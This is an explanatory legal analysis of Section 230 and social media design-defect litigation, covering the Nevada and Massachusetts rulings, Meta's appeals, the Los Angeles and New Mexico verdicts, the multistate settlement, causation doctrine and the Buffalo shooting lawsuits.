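State supreme courts have recently been more receptive to design claims than Gonzalez Rogers was. The Nevada Supreme Court's *TikTok, Inc. v. Dist. Ct. (State of Nev.)* (2025) applied the reasoning of *Lemmon* to features such as endless scroll, autoplay and notifications. It held that Section 230 does not protect content-neutral design features merely because they interact with third-party content. In April 2026 the court applied that ruling to Instagram, Facebook and Messenger, and it has also rejected Snap's Section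 230 defense, according to the Nevada Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ford Wins Major Court Victory*).

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) gives a fuller argument. Massachusetts alleged that Instagram exploits teenagers' fear of missing out. By default the app sends about forty types of notification, and some posts vanish after 24 hours. When a user swipes to refresh the feed, Instagram allegedly deliberately delays showing anything new, which the state compared to a slot machine.

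The court thought the phrase "treated as the publisher" could cover either any claim about a publisher's activities, as Meta argued, or only the kind of liability that publishers faced in defamation law. It chose the narrower meaning after considering why Congress had passed Section 230. In Massachusetts, Section 230 now bars a claim only if the claim seeks to hold the platform liable both for giving information to others and for what that information says.

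The Fourth Circuit had used nearly the same test in *M.P.* and ruled for Meta. The results differ because the plaintiffs alleged different harms. M.P. alleged that Facebook had fed racist posts to a man who then murdered her father, so her claim depended on what the posts said. Massachusetts alleged that Instagram's features kept teenagers on the app regardless of what the posts said. The Massachusetts court distinguished *Force*, *Dyroff* and *Yolo* on the same ground, because the injuries in those cases came from Hamas's messages, a drug sale that users had arranged, and bullying.

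On this reasoning, Section 230 did not bar the claims over notifications, endless scroll, autoplay or disappearing posts. Meta also appeared to have written the notifications itself. Nor did Section 230 bar the claim over age checks, because the state said that younger children were especially vulnerable to the same features. The court distinguished a case in which a trafficking victim had wanted age and identity checks to stop traffickers from contacting people, because that claim was about what the traffickers communicated. Whether Section 230 bars a claim over missing age checks can therefore depend on whether the alleged harm comes from what users communicate.

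The court declined to follow Gonzalez Rogers because she did not appear to have considered the history of publisher liability. It also declined to rely on *Lemmon*, observing that the speed filter was dangerous whether or not anyone posted the result, while Instagram's features are "publishing tools". This makes the Massachusetts ruling less vulnerable than Nevada's. If the US Supreme Court decided that endless scroll is an editorial choice, it would undermine Nevada's distinction between design and content, but the Massachusetts court has already accepted that the features are part of publishing.

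Goldman wrote in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* that the decision severely limits Section 230 in Massachusetts, or perhaps eliminates it. It is fair to call the limits severe, but Section 230 still bars some claims there. Ruiz the baker would still lose if he sued a platform over Dana's false post, because his claim depends entirely on what Dana wrote.

### Would dull posts hook anyone?

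Platforms object that no feature can addict anyone by itself. Most people would close an app within a minute if it had endless scroll, autoplay and constant notifications but showed only videos of drying paint. On this view, people who spend hours on Instagram stay for the posts, so a claim about addictive features is really a claim about content. After losing a trial in Los Angeles, Meta similarly argued that the plaintiff was addicted to third-party content, not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

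The Massachusetts court answered that a feature may need content to work even if that content is not the source of the harm. The state's comparison with a slot machine helps explain this, since the machine needs symbols on its reels but the symbols don't harm the gambler. The comparison is imperfect, because people open Instagram to see the posts, while gamblers don't play to see the symbols.

One way to separate a feature's effect from the effect of the content is to keep the posts the same and change only the feature. Suppose two groups of teenagers receive identical videos in the same order, but each video starts automatically for the first group, while the second group has to tap. If the first group watches for 90 minutes and the second for 60, autoplay caused the extra 30 minutes, even though neither group would have kept watching dull videos. A design claim can be limited to those 30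 minutes and any harm they caused.

This reply is much weaker for a recommendation algorithm. An experimenter can switch off autoplay without changing the posts, but the algorithm affects people by changing which posts they see and in what order. That is probably why judges who agree about age checks still disagree about recommendations.

The reply also depends on the injury. A teenager who stays up until three watching videos loses the same amount of sleep whether they show puppies or stunts. But an eating disorder may have more to do with what the teenager watched than with how long. According to Heartland Daily News, Kuhl acknowledged that a jury might find that the plaintiffs' harms "resulted from the content to which they were exposed". She later held, in the case of a plaintiff known as K.G.M., that a feature such as endless scroll can be a cause of harm even if the content it led the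 user to was also harmful. Some complaints make both kinds of allegation. Nevada alleges that Meta's features make young people spend more time on its apps, and also that the features expose some young people to harmful material, such as posts that encourage a negative body image. Meta has a much stronger defense against the second allegation.

### Meta's textual argument

Meta also argues from the statute's wording in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the US Supreme Court to review the Nevada decision. The petition applies the newspaper comparison from *M.P.* to design features. Meta argues that a state would be treating a newspaper as a publisher if it told the paper how big to make its headlines or how many days to run a column, and that the same is true when a state objects to endless scroll or to posts that disappear after 24 hours. Section 230 protects platforms from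 being treated as "publisher or speaker", and Meta adds that "publisher" would be redundant if it covered only responsibility for what a post says, because "speaker" already covers that.

The newspaper comparison is persuasive as a description of what publishers do. The argument about "speaker" is weaker, because defamation law distinguished the person who made a statement from a newspaper that repeated it. Congress could have named both "publisher" and "speaker" simply to protect platforms from both kinds of liability.

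Meta also argues that lower courts uniformly protected publishers' editorial functions until recently, and that Congress accepted this when it amended Section 230 in 2018 without changing subsection (c)(1). But the Ninth Circuit had already held in *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016) that Section 230 does not bar a claim merely because publishing played a part in causing the injury. The court let a woman sue a modeling website over her claim that it had failed to warn her about two men who were using it to find victims.

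Meta counts eight courts on its side and four against. That overstates its support, because several of the eight ruled in cases where third-party content had caused the injury, and the Massachusetts court would have decided those cases the same way. Meta also lists the Ninth Circuit among the eight without citing *Lemmon*, the decision Nevada relied on.

### Design claims over the example feed

The family of the teenager who copied the stunt would gain little by calling the feed a defective product. The teenager got hurt by imitating what the video showed, so the claim still depends on content. *Lemmon*'s footnote supports this reading, since it would have stopped the parents from blaming Snap for posts of other people speeding. The Massachusetts test would probably bar the claim too.

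The family would have a better case if the platform had awarded a badge to users who filmed themselves on a rooftop. The badge would be the platform's own incentive, like Snapchat's trophies, and the platform could withdraw it without removing or reordering any video.

Suppose the teenager never copied the stunt but watched videos until three every morning and became ill from lack of sleep. The family could sue over autoplay and endless scroll. Courts in Massachusetts and Nevada would not bar the claim under Section 230, and Kuhl's reasoning supports it, but Gonzalez Rogers would bar it because ending the feed means showing fewer posts. If the teenager were really 12 and had signed up by entering a second birth date, Gonzalez Rogers could also allow a claim over the age check.

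The family might also blame the platform for giving a weight of 10 to its prediction that the teenager would watch to the end. An employee set that weight without a particular video in mind, and the family could say that its purpose was to prolong viewing, whatever the subject. Kuhl's approach could allow this argument. But cutting the weight to 1 would move the friend's photo above the stunt video, so fixing the alleged defect would require the platform to reorder other people's posts. For Gonzalez Rogers, that makes it a claim about publishing. Under the Massachusetts test, the reordering would not decide the matter, and the family would have to show that the weight kept the teenager awake regardless of what the videos contained.

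## When the shield is decided, and what trials have found

A platform with a good Section 230 defense still has to wait for a court to accept it. In an American civil case, the defendant can ask the judge to dismiss the complaint at the outset. If the judge refuses, the case moves to discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. The defendant can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. If that fails, the case goes to trial, and the defendant normally can't appeal until the trial is over.

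Lawsuits get more expensive in their later stages. Engine, an advocacy group for startups, has estimated that a motion to dismiss costs between $15,000 and $80,000, and that a case can cost more than $500,000 by the end of discovery. These figures are rough because legal bills vary widely, and Engine has a stake in the debate because it wants to keep Section 230. If Dana had posted her accusation against Ruiz on a neighborhood forum that takes in $60,000 a year, the forum would probably beat Ruiz's lawsuit eventually. But if winning cost $500,000, the forum would spend more than eight years' income, so the owner would be better off deleting the post as soon as Ruiz complained.

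Meta can afford the lawyers, but discovery also gives plaintiffs access to its internal documents. According to EPIC, the states that sued Meta relied heavily on internal research and messages obtained this way, which showed that the company understood the risks its designs posed to minors. The states might never have seen those documents if a judge had dismissed their case at the start. The same early dismissal that can save a small forum from ruin can also keep a plaintiff from getting evidence about how a product works.

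### Why Meta could not appeal at once

Meta asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to dismiss the claims of the states and school districts, but she let most of them continue. Meta then appealed without asking her permission. She had refused its request to appeal before trial in an earlier round, against individual plaintiffs. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the new appeal on August 10, 2026, in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). The companies still face more than 3,000 federal lawsuits, according to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026).

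Federal appeals courts generally hear a case once, after the trial court has finished with it. A narrow exception, called the collateral order doctrine, allows an immediate appeal from a ruling that meets three conditions:

1. It conclusively decides the disputed question.
2. It resolves an important issue that is completely separate from the merits of the case.
3. An appeals court could not effectively review it after final judgment.

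Meta's appeal depended on the third condition, which in turn depends on whether Section 230 provides immunity from suit or a defense to liability. Immunity from suit, which government officials often have, is a right not to go through the case at all, so an appeal after trial comes too late to protect it. A defense to liability is a reason the defendant should not lose. An appeals court can still enforce that defense after trial by throwing out the verdict, although it can't give back the time and money the defendant spent.

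Judge Jacqueline Nguyen held for the court that Section 230 is only a defense to liability. She reasoned that a statute normally has to be explicit if it guarantees freedom from trial, and that Congress knows how to write such a guarantee. One antitrust exemption, for example, gives "immunity from suit" and a right not to bear the "cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial". Subsection (c)(1) contains no similar language.

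Meta's best textual argument came from a sentence in subsection (e)(3) that bars both any "cause of action" and any "liability" under inconsistent state law. Meta argued that if the second term already rules out liability, the first must rule out the lawsuit itself. Nguyen suggested that "cause of action" might instead cover suits that ask for a court order rather than damages, and "liability" might cover orders from state agencies, which need no lawsuit. Congress might also have repeated itself to be safe. She pointed out that this sentence was missing from the original House bill, and that the later report described the changes to that bill as "minor modifications".

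Her explanations are somewhat speculative, since she cited nothing to show that Congress had state agencies in mind. But because the sentence covers only state and local law, Meta's reading would oddly give a platform immunity from suit against a state negligence claim and not against a federal terrorism claim like the one in *Force*.

Nguyen found that Meta failed the other two conditions too. Gonzalez Rogers had let the failure-to-warn claims proceed only "for now" and was willing to look at Section 230 again. A judge also must examine what each claim alleges before deciding whether Section 230 bars it, so the issue is not separate from the merits.

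### The objections, and other courts

In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Cope (2026) set out EFF's objections. She argued that courts should not lightly treat a statute's words as redundant. She also faulted the judges for ignoring a passage in *Roommates.com*, where a larger panel of the same court said that Section 230 must protect websites "from having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". She thinks the ruling will hurt small hosts most and that they will delete lawful posts in response to weak threats. Techdirt, the site Mike Masnick founded, similarly calls cheap early dismissal the law's main benefit.

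The *Roommates.com* passage is the most awkward for Nguyen, who cited that decision several times without discussing it. She would presumably answer the passage as she did the court's other references to "immunity from suit", by saying that none of those cases involved the question of whether a platform could appeal before trial, so none settled it.

Cope is right that the ruling raises costs when a trial judge wrongly refuses to apply Section 230. But judges can still dismiss a case at the outset or permit an early appeal, so she goes too far in warning that anyone who hosts other people's speech would have to endure discovery, summary judgment or trial first. EPIC argues that without the single-appeal rule, parties could prolong a case indefinitely, and make it more expensive, by appealing each decision. Meta's appeal began in 2024, and nearly two years later the court had decided only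 that Meta appealed too soon.

Under the rule, when a judge dismisses a whole lawsuit, the case is over and the plaintiff can appeal immediately, as the plaintiffs did in *Force*, *Lemmon*, *Anderson* and *M.P.* But a platform that loses a motion to dismiss has to go through a trial or settle.

Nguyen found that only one other federal appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, had directly decided the point. It reached the same conclusion in *General Steel v. Chumley* (2016), partly because immunity from suit usually belongs to government officials. The Fourth Circuit had described Section 230 as an immunity from suit in *Nemet Chevrolet v. Consumeraffairs.com* (2009). But the website had won and the plaintiff was appealing, so the court did not have to decide what a losing website could do.

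State courts follow their own rules on early appeals, and two of them were more willing to allow one. The Massachusetts high court found early review appropriate before it ruled against Meta, according to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026). The Nevada Supreme Court agreed to hear Meta's petitions because an appeal after judgment may be inadequate when an immunity could bar a case altogether, and it also ruled against Meta.

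### The Los Angeles verdict

The first of Judge Kuhl's cases to reach a jury was brought by K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said the apps had addicted her and damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled with her before trial, which left Meta and Google, YouTube's owner, as the defendants.

In March 2026 the jury found that both companies had negligently designed features such as infinite scroll and autoplay and had failed to warn users about the risks, as Scientific American (2026) reported. The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%. It then added $3 million in punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, and divided them in the same proportion. Meta's total was $4.2 million and YouTube's was $1.8 million.

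To respect Section 230 while letting the design claim go forward, the trial court told the jurors not to consider the content of the posts and videos K.G.M. had seen. The jurors then had the hard task of deciding how much better off K.G.M. would have been with the same videos but without the disputed features. They may have managed it, but a verdict doesn't include the jury's reasons or a separate figure for each feature, so a company can't tell from it whether removing autoplay alone would have been enough.

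In June, Meta asked Kuhl to throw out the verdict under Section 230, arguing that the verdict blamed third-party content for the addiction, Law360 reported. Kuhl refused, and both companies have appealed.

The verdict decides only the dispute between K.G.M. and two companies, so no other judge has to follow it. The jury in the next case will hear evidence about a different young person and may disagree. But lawyers on both sides now have one example of what a jury will do with these claims, and they can use it to price settlements. An appeal could change the law, because a published decision by a California appeals court would bind the state's trial judges. That court would have to address Meta's argument about content, and it would have a full trial record available.

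### The New Mexico verdict

A Santa Fe jury ruled against Meta in the same week. New Mexico's attorney general had sued under the state's Unfair Practices Act, after investigators posed as children on Meta's apps and recorded the sexual solicitations they received. The jury found that Meta had made misleading statements about safety and had taken unconscionable advantage of children's inexperience. It set civil penalties of $375 million, which implies at least 75,000 violations, since the law allows at most $5,000 for each.

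New Mexico relied partly on Meta's own words, which made Section 230 a weaker defense than it was in Los Angeles. When a company tells parents its app is safe, the statement is its own, and the duty not to mislead customers applies even to businesses that publish nothing. But the state also blamed Meta for using algorithms to spread harmful material to children, though it said it was not suing over the material itself. Gonzalez Rogers would probably have rejected that part of the case, as she did the claims over recommendation algorithms.

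In the second stage, a judge without a jury decided the state's claim that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community. On August 7, 2026, the judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for young people's mental health, bringing New Mexico's total to almost $950 million, Stanciuc reported. Meta had said after the jury's verdict that it would appeal.

The New Mexico total is more than 150 times the Los Angeles award, but the two measure different things. K.G.M.'s compensation covered one person's injuries. New Mexico's penalties depended on the number of violations, and the state did not have to prove how badly any particular child had suffered.

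### The settlement with the states

The federal trial of the states' claims was due to open in Oakland on August 18, 2026. Meta had asked the Ninth Circuit for an emergency delay, but the court dismissed the appeal and found the request moot. Four states were to go first, and Stanciuc put their demand at $1.4 trillion. Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in June that a trial must settle factual disputes about alleged deception, harmful design and what Meta knew about users under 13, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

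Eight days into the trial, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion. Texas reached a separate agreement for more than $1 billion. Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* puts the guaranteed part of the main settlement at $12 billion. According to EPIC, the remaining 30% or so depends on whether TikTok and YouTube accept matching restrictions and make their own payments. On August 26, Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment, which makes the settlement enforceable as a court order. According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), this started a six-month deadline for the product changes.

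The table draws mainly on the list in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The last column separates changes to the product's design from changes to what it recommends.

| Subject | What Meta must do for users under 18 | Does it change which posts the app selects? |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Stop access after two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, unless a parent lifts the limit | No |
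| Night use | Block access from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the block | No |
| Notifications | Turn them off by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours | No |
| Likes and reactions | Hide the counts by default | No |
| Image filters | Remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | No |
| Autoplay | Let teenagers turn it off, and let parents require this | No |
| Feed | Offer a chronological feed with no personalization, and let parents make it the default | Yes, if the teenager or a parent chooses it |
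| Harmful content | Keep and improve existing safety measures, and answer 90% of teenagers' reports within six hours | Possibly, if Meta removes or demotes posts |

According to IAPP's *Getting to yes on safe social media for teens*, the daily limit shuts off everything except direct messages and settings. If other platforms agree to similar terms, the limit falls to one hour and the night block expands to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

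Most of these terms control when teenagers can use the apps and for how long. The personalized feed remains the default, and infinite scroll stays. Techopedia quoted one critic who complained, "The states put a meter on the machine." That is a fair description, but these limits will help some teenagers a good deal. Someone who watches videos until three every morning would lose access at midnight, and probably earlier. But if the teenager in the example feed were using Instagram, the stunt video could still come first in the first minute of use. It would disappear from the main feed only if the teenager or a parent switched to a chronological feed of followed accounts, because the performer is a stranger.

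The settlement also goes further than Gonzalez Rogers's rulings. Meta has agreed to give teenagers control of autoplay and to set default time limits, although she had barred the claims over both. Because a company can agree in a settlement to do things that a court might not have had the power to order after a trial, the terms are not evidence that Section 230 allows those claims.

JURIST reports that Meta admits no wrongdoing in the settlement. An independent auditor will report to a committee of attorneys general, and the courts can enforce the terms, most of which last ten years, but private citizens gain no new right to sue if Meta breaks them. The settlement also expressly sets no standard of care outside the participating jurisdictions, so a plaintiff elsewhere can't use the two-hour limit to show what the law requires of a careful company. Individuals and school districts keep their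 own claims, and the first school-district trials are due in February 2027.

### Meta's petitions to the Supreme Court

Meta could have obtained a nationwide ruling much sooner through the Nevada case. In its August 2026 *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, it asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether Section 230, and separately the First Amendment, protects editorial decisions about how to publish third-party content.

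Meta's petition avoids the problem that ended its appeal in the Ninth Circuit. The US Supreme Court can generally review a state court's decision only after a final judgment, and the Nevada case had not gone to trial. But Meta had reached the Nevada Supreme Court by asking it for a special order against the trial court. Under a 2020 decision that Meta cites, the US Supreme Court can treat such a proceeding as a separate case with its own final judgment.

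Meta called the case an "excellent vehicle" because it raised both questions as pure points of law that would decide the outcome. It warned that the Court was unlikely to see an equally suitable case soon. Later that month Meta filed a second petition, against the Massachusetts ruling, as MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026) reported. By the end of August the Court had not said whether it would hear either case.

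By then the settlement had made both petitions less likely to succeed, because Nevada and Massachusetts are among the 47 states that signed it. If the agreement ends their lawsuits, the Supreme Court would have no live dispute to decide. When the losing side settles, the Court ordinarily leaves the lower court's decision in place. So Meta may have paid to end two lawsuits without overturning the rulings it was challenging. Those rulings would remain law in both states, where private plaintiffs could still cite them against Meta and other platforms.

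## Whether the recommendation caused the harm

A plaintiff who gets past Section 230 still has to prove that the platform did something the law forbids and that this caused the injury. In a negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the platform owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused harm as a result.

Causation has two parts. Cause in fact means the harm would not have happened without the platform's conduct. If the teenager in the example feed would have seen the stunt video anyway, ranking it first may have made no difference. Proximate cause means the harm was a sufficiently direct and foreseeable result of that conduct. Courts need this requirement because every injury has countless causes in fact. For example, the teenager would not have copied the video if nobody had invented the smartphone, but no court would hold the inventor liable.

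In a civil case, the plaintiff must show that causation is more likely than not, and evidence about averages often falls short of that. Suppose 10 in 100 teenagers become depressed when using a feed without autoplay, and 15 in 100 when using the same feed with it. Autoplay then accounts for 5 of every 15 cases, so the chance that it caused any one teenager's depression is about a third. If the rate with autoplay were 25 in 100, the chance would be 15 out of 25, or 60%. The general formula is:

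Probability of causation = (R − 1) / R

Here R is the risk with the feature divided by the risk without it. The result exceeds one half only if the feature more than doubles the risk. Courts have used this arithmetic in lawsuits over drugs and toxic chemicals, though they disagree about how strictly to apply it. A plaintiff can also add evidence about her own history. Even so, a feature could harm many teenagers, most of whom could not prove that it harmed them.

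### Twitter v. Taamneh

On January 1, 2017, Abdulkadir Masharipov killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on behalf of the Islamic State. The American relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under the Anti-Terrorism Act for aiding and abetting the attack. The family alleged that the companies had known for years that the Islamic State was recruiting and raising money on their platforms, and that their algorithms had recommended its material to likely sympathizers.

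In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies without relying on Section 230. Justice Thomas took the test for aiding and abetting from *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 case about a burglar who had killed a man during a break-in. The burglar's partner, Linda Hamilton, had kept the accounts and handled the proceeds of his thefts for years. A court held her liable for the killing although she was not there. Under that test, a plaintiff must prove that:

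1. The person the defendant helped committed a wrongful act that caused an injury.
2. The defendant was generally aware of playing a part in illegal activity when giving the help.
3. The defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrongful act.

Thomas explained that the last two requirements work together, so a plaintiff with weaker evidence of knowledge needs stronger evidence of help, and vice versa. The aim is to hold people liable when they consciously and culpably take part in someone else's wrong.

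The Court accepted that the companies knew the Islamic State was using their platforms. But the group had opened accounts as anyone could, and the family did not allege that Masharipov had used the platforms or that the group had used them to plan the Reina attack. The family mainly complained that the companies had not done enough to remove the group, but it could not identify a duty that required them to do so. Thomas compared the companies to telephone providers, which do not aid a drug deal merely because the dealers arrange it by phone.

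The family argued that recommending the Islamic State's material was more active than hosting it. Thomas answered that the algorithms were part of the platforms' ordinary infrastructure and matched any content, including the Islamic State's, with any user likely to view it. He said the result might be different if a platform consciously and selectively promoted a terrorist group's content, for example if an employee raised the scores of its videos.

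A family suing over the stunt video would not have to meet this test. Negligence requires carelessness rather than a culpable choice to help someone. A platform might be careless precisely because its formula treats a dangerous stunt like any other video. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately in *Taamneh* that other allegations and evidence could lead to different conclusions. Even so, the decision makes it very hard to hold a platform liable for terrorism based on a general-purpose algorithm, whether or not Section 230 applies.

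### The Buffalo lawsuits

On May 14, 2022, Payton Gendron, an 18-year-old white supremacist, drove more than 200 miles to a Tops supermarket in a mostly Black neighborhood of Buffalo, New York. He killed ten Black people, wounded three others, and livestreamed the attack on Twitch, which Amazon owns. He had planned it for months, motivated by the Great Replacement Theory, which claims that others are deliberately replacing white populations. According to Peltz, he admitted at a 2023 hearing that he had acted out of hatred and had believed what he read on the internet. He is serving a life sentence for murder under state law. In late November 2026, a federal court was still choosing the jury for a hate crime trial in which he could face the death penalty.

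Survivors and victims' relatives brought four lawsuits against the shooter's parents, social media companies and others. They accused the companies of negligence and of selling defective products without adequate warnings. They alleged that features such as autoplay and overnight notifications had addicted and isolated the shooter, and that recommendation algorithms had fed him racist and violent material. MediaPost's *Platforms Defeat Suit Over Buffalo Mass Shooting* adds that the 2023 complaint blamed the platforms for letting him learn about weapons.

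The plaintiffs conceded that the First Amendment protected the racist posts and that Section 230 barred them from suing merely because those posts had motivated the shooter. They said they were suing the companies as product designers. The plaintiffs proposed remedies including a feed that ends, better parental controls and an easier way to delete an account.

In March 2024, Judge Paula Feroleto refused to dismiss the claims. She accepted the plaintiffs' argument about product design, but wrote that the companies' Section 230 defense "may ultimately prove true". The companies appealed at once, as New York's rules allowed.

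### The reversal in July 2025

New York's intermediate appeals court reversed her decision 3–2. Lindley followed *Force* and *M.P.* in holding that Section 230 barred the claims, and added that the First Amendment protected the companies. He did not believe the lawsuits were really about addiction. The plaintiffs did not allege, and in his view could not plausibly allege, that the shooter would have murdered Black people if he had become addicted to cooking tutorials or cat videos.

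Lindley also said the plaintiffs would lose on causation if they relied on addiction alone, because nobody could reasonably conclude that addictive features, regardless of content, had caused a mass murder. The shooter's own crimes had broken the causal chain.

Unless the plaintiffs discussed the racist posts, they could not easily explain why an addicted teenager had become a murderer. But the more they said about the posts, the more they seemed to be suing over publishing.

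Lindley slightly overstated the bind. If a bar keeps serving a drunk customer who then drives into someone, the victim can blame the bar even though the crash also required a car. The Buffalo plaintiffs could similarly say that the companies' wrong was the addictive design, even though the harm also required racist posts. The Ninth Circuit accepted in *Internet Brands* that a claim can survive Section 230 even when publishing was one cause of the injury. This argument helps the plaintiffs with Section 230, but it doesn't show that the murders were foreseeable.

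Judge Nowak, joined by Judge Bannister, dissented and began by quoting the shooter, "I'm a literal addict to my phone". Nowak thought overnight notifications and endless scroll were no different from Snapchat's speed filter, because all of them encouraged people to use an app unsafely. He also thought that a platform that pushes different content to different people helps develop that content, which would make the platform a content provider. He warned that if the First Amendment blocked every tort claim involving speech, patients could not sue doctors who failed to explain the risks of an operation. He would have left proximate cause to a jury.

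That same week, the same court allowed a lawsuit over the shooting to proceed against MEAN LLC, a gun company (Insurance Journal, *New York Court Blocks Suit Against Social Media Giants*, 2025). So the shooter's crime did not automatically end the case against every business connected with the attack.

### When a crime breaks the chain

New York courts usually let a jury decide proximate cause, but a judge can decide it if someone else's later act was too extraordinary to foresee. Two rulings about public housing show how hard it is to predict which acts courts will consider unforeseeable.

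In *Santiago v. New York City Housing Authority* (1984), a woman could not get back into her building because the outer door had jammed, and an unknown attacker shot her in the leg. The New York Court of Appeals held that the housing authority was not liable for failing to repair the door because the shooting was extraordinary and unforeseeable.

The same court reached the opposite result in 2023 in *Scurry v. New York City Housing Authority*, where intruders entered through doors that allegedly did not lock and attacked particular residents. The authority argued that attackers who had planned to target someone would have found a way in anyway. According to New York Appellate Digest (2023), the court held that targeting the victims did not break the chain of causation, because the duty to lock outer doors exists to protect against intruders. It added that an attacker's planning is relevant,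 and left open the possibility that a landlord would not be liable for a sufficiently elaborate attack.

One way to reconcile the two cases is to ask what the duty was meant to prevent. A lock is there to keep attackers out, but people want a jammed door repaired mostly so they can come and go. The Buffalo plaintiffs had a similar difficulty, because a duty to avoid addictive design most obviously protects users from lost sleep, anxiety and depression. Protecting strangers from a user who decides to kill them is much further from its purpose.

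### The decision of November 23, 2026

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, scheduled argument for September 15, 2026. Its *Case Issue Statements* (2026) listed whether social media platforms are products as one of the questions. On November 23 the court upheld the dismissal 4–3. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, describes the split as 3–1–3 because Judge Caitlin Halligan joined the majority but wrote a separate opinion that agreed with much of the dissent.

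In an unsigned, six-paragraph opinion, the majority held that the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that design defects at Meta, Google and Reddit proximately caused the shooting. It reasoned that even if every allegation was true, the attack was not a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of how those companies had designed and run their platforms, and was so extraordinary that it broke the causal chain as a matter of law, leaving nothing for a jury to decide.

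That was enough to end the claims against the three companies, so the majority did not decide whether Section 230 also protected them. Dunya News' *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, could suggest otherwise because it begins by saying that the court let a ruling on immunity stand. The court left the companies' victory in place but neither approved nor rejected Lindley's reading of Section 230 as applied to them.

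The majority did rely on Section 230 in rejecting the claims against Discord, Twitch, Amazon and 4chan. The plaintiffs had argued that the shield did not apply because these services were addictive by design, but they had not specified which features made them so. Without such features, the complaint was only about what other people had posted. The dissenting judges agreed that the claims against Twitch, Discord and 4chan should fail for lack of those allegations. Lindley had earlier pointed out that the shooter had used Twitch's livestreaming only a few times before the attack, and that nobody alleged he was addicted to it.

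A footnote limited the ruling on causation to cases like this one, in which the addictive features allegedly harmed the shooter and not the plaintiffs directly. The ruling therefore doesn't apply to a teenager who sues in New York over her own addiction.

Halligan went further. She thought the plaintiffs had properly alleged that the companies "tortiously designed addictive products", and had "little doubt" that a plaintiff could connect a platform's design to harm to young users' mental health. She joined the majority because she did not find the shooting foreseeable, for several reasons:

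- The shooter had planned the attack painstakingly, and it was extraordinarily violent.
- She knew of no court that had held that provocative content proximately caused someone to commit a violent crime.
- If a correlation between social media use and a type of crime were enough, platforms could be liable for a vast range of their users' acts.
- The plaintiffs themselves accepted that racist content was a necessary link in the chain.

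Her point about earlier cases is well supported. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), for instance, the Sixth Circuit rejected a lawsuit against makers of video games, a film and websites after a 14-year-old shot three classmates dead in Kentucky. The court thought murder was too unlikely a response to such material. But those companies sold the same material to everyone and did not select more of it for the boy as he watched.

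Halligan also doubted that Section 230 covers recommendations tailored to each user. In a 2011 case about a blog, her court had endorsed a test based on whether a defendant was performing a publisher's traditional editorial functions. She wrote that this "does little to answer" whether modern platforms are performing such functions.

Judge Jenny Rivera, writing for the three dissenters, would have let the claims against Meta, Google and Reddit proceed. She pointed to the shooter's diary, in which he called himself an online addict and wrote that his mental health had become much worse. She thought a jury should decide whether how common mass shootings have become put the companies on notice that their products could trigger one.

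Rivera and the majority seem to disagree partly about how precisely a company must foresee the harm. Nobody at YouTube could have predicted that this teenager would attack this supermarket, but by 2022 it was predictable that some isolated young man would absorb racist material online and shoot strangers, as Dylann Roof had done in Charleston in 2015. Courts usually require a defendant to foresee only the general kind of harm, which favors Rivera. The majority has the stronger argument on scale, because hundreds of millions of people use these feeds without killing anyone. On balance, the majority's result is easier to defend than its decision to keep the question from a jury, especially after *Scurry*.

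Goldman suspects that Rivera's opinion began as the majority opinion and that Halligan then changed sides. Even if that guess is wrong, the votes should worry the companies, because four of the seven judges thought the plaintiffs had properly alleged defective, addictive design, and none of those four endorsed a Section 230 defense for Meta, Google or Reddit.

### Three causal chains

The Buffalo plaintiffs had to prove one of the longest causal chains in this area of law. The table compares it with two others.

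| | Harm to the user | Harm by the user to others | Harm from a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | K.G.M.'s depression | The Buffalo shooting | Dana's post about Ruiz |
| What happens after the recommendation | The user keeps watching and becomes ill, or copies what a video shows | The user comes to believe something, decides to act on it, and injures someone | A reader believes the statement |
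| Usually hardest to prove | That the platform, and not something else in the user's life, made the difference | That the user's act was foreseeable | How much money the victim lost |
| Section 230 | Courts disagree, especially about design claims | Usually bars the claim | Almost always bars the claim |

Harm from a false statement is the easiest to prove. Defamation law protects reputation, which suffers as soon as readers believe the lie, so nobody has to commit a crime or fall ill first. If the platform showed Dana's post to 5,000 of Ruiz's neighbours and only 200 of them would have seen it otherwise, the company's records could show that the other 4,800 saw it because of the recommendation. Courts may also presume some damage when a statement accuses a tradesman of cheating customers, although the First Amendment limits this.

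But Section 230 would still defeat Ruiz's claim. The Buffalo case was the reverse. The causal chain was too weak, so the highest court never had to decide whether Section 230 protected Meta, Google and Reddit. A platform can therefore escape liability for a recommendation that plainly caused harm, and a plaintiff with a good argument against Section 230 protection may still be unable to prove causation.

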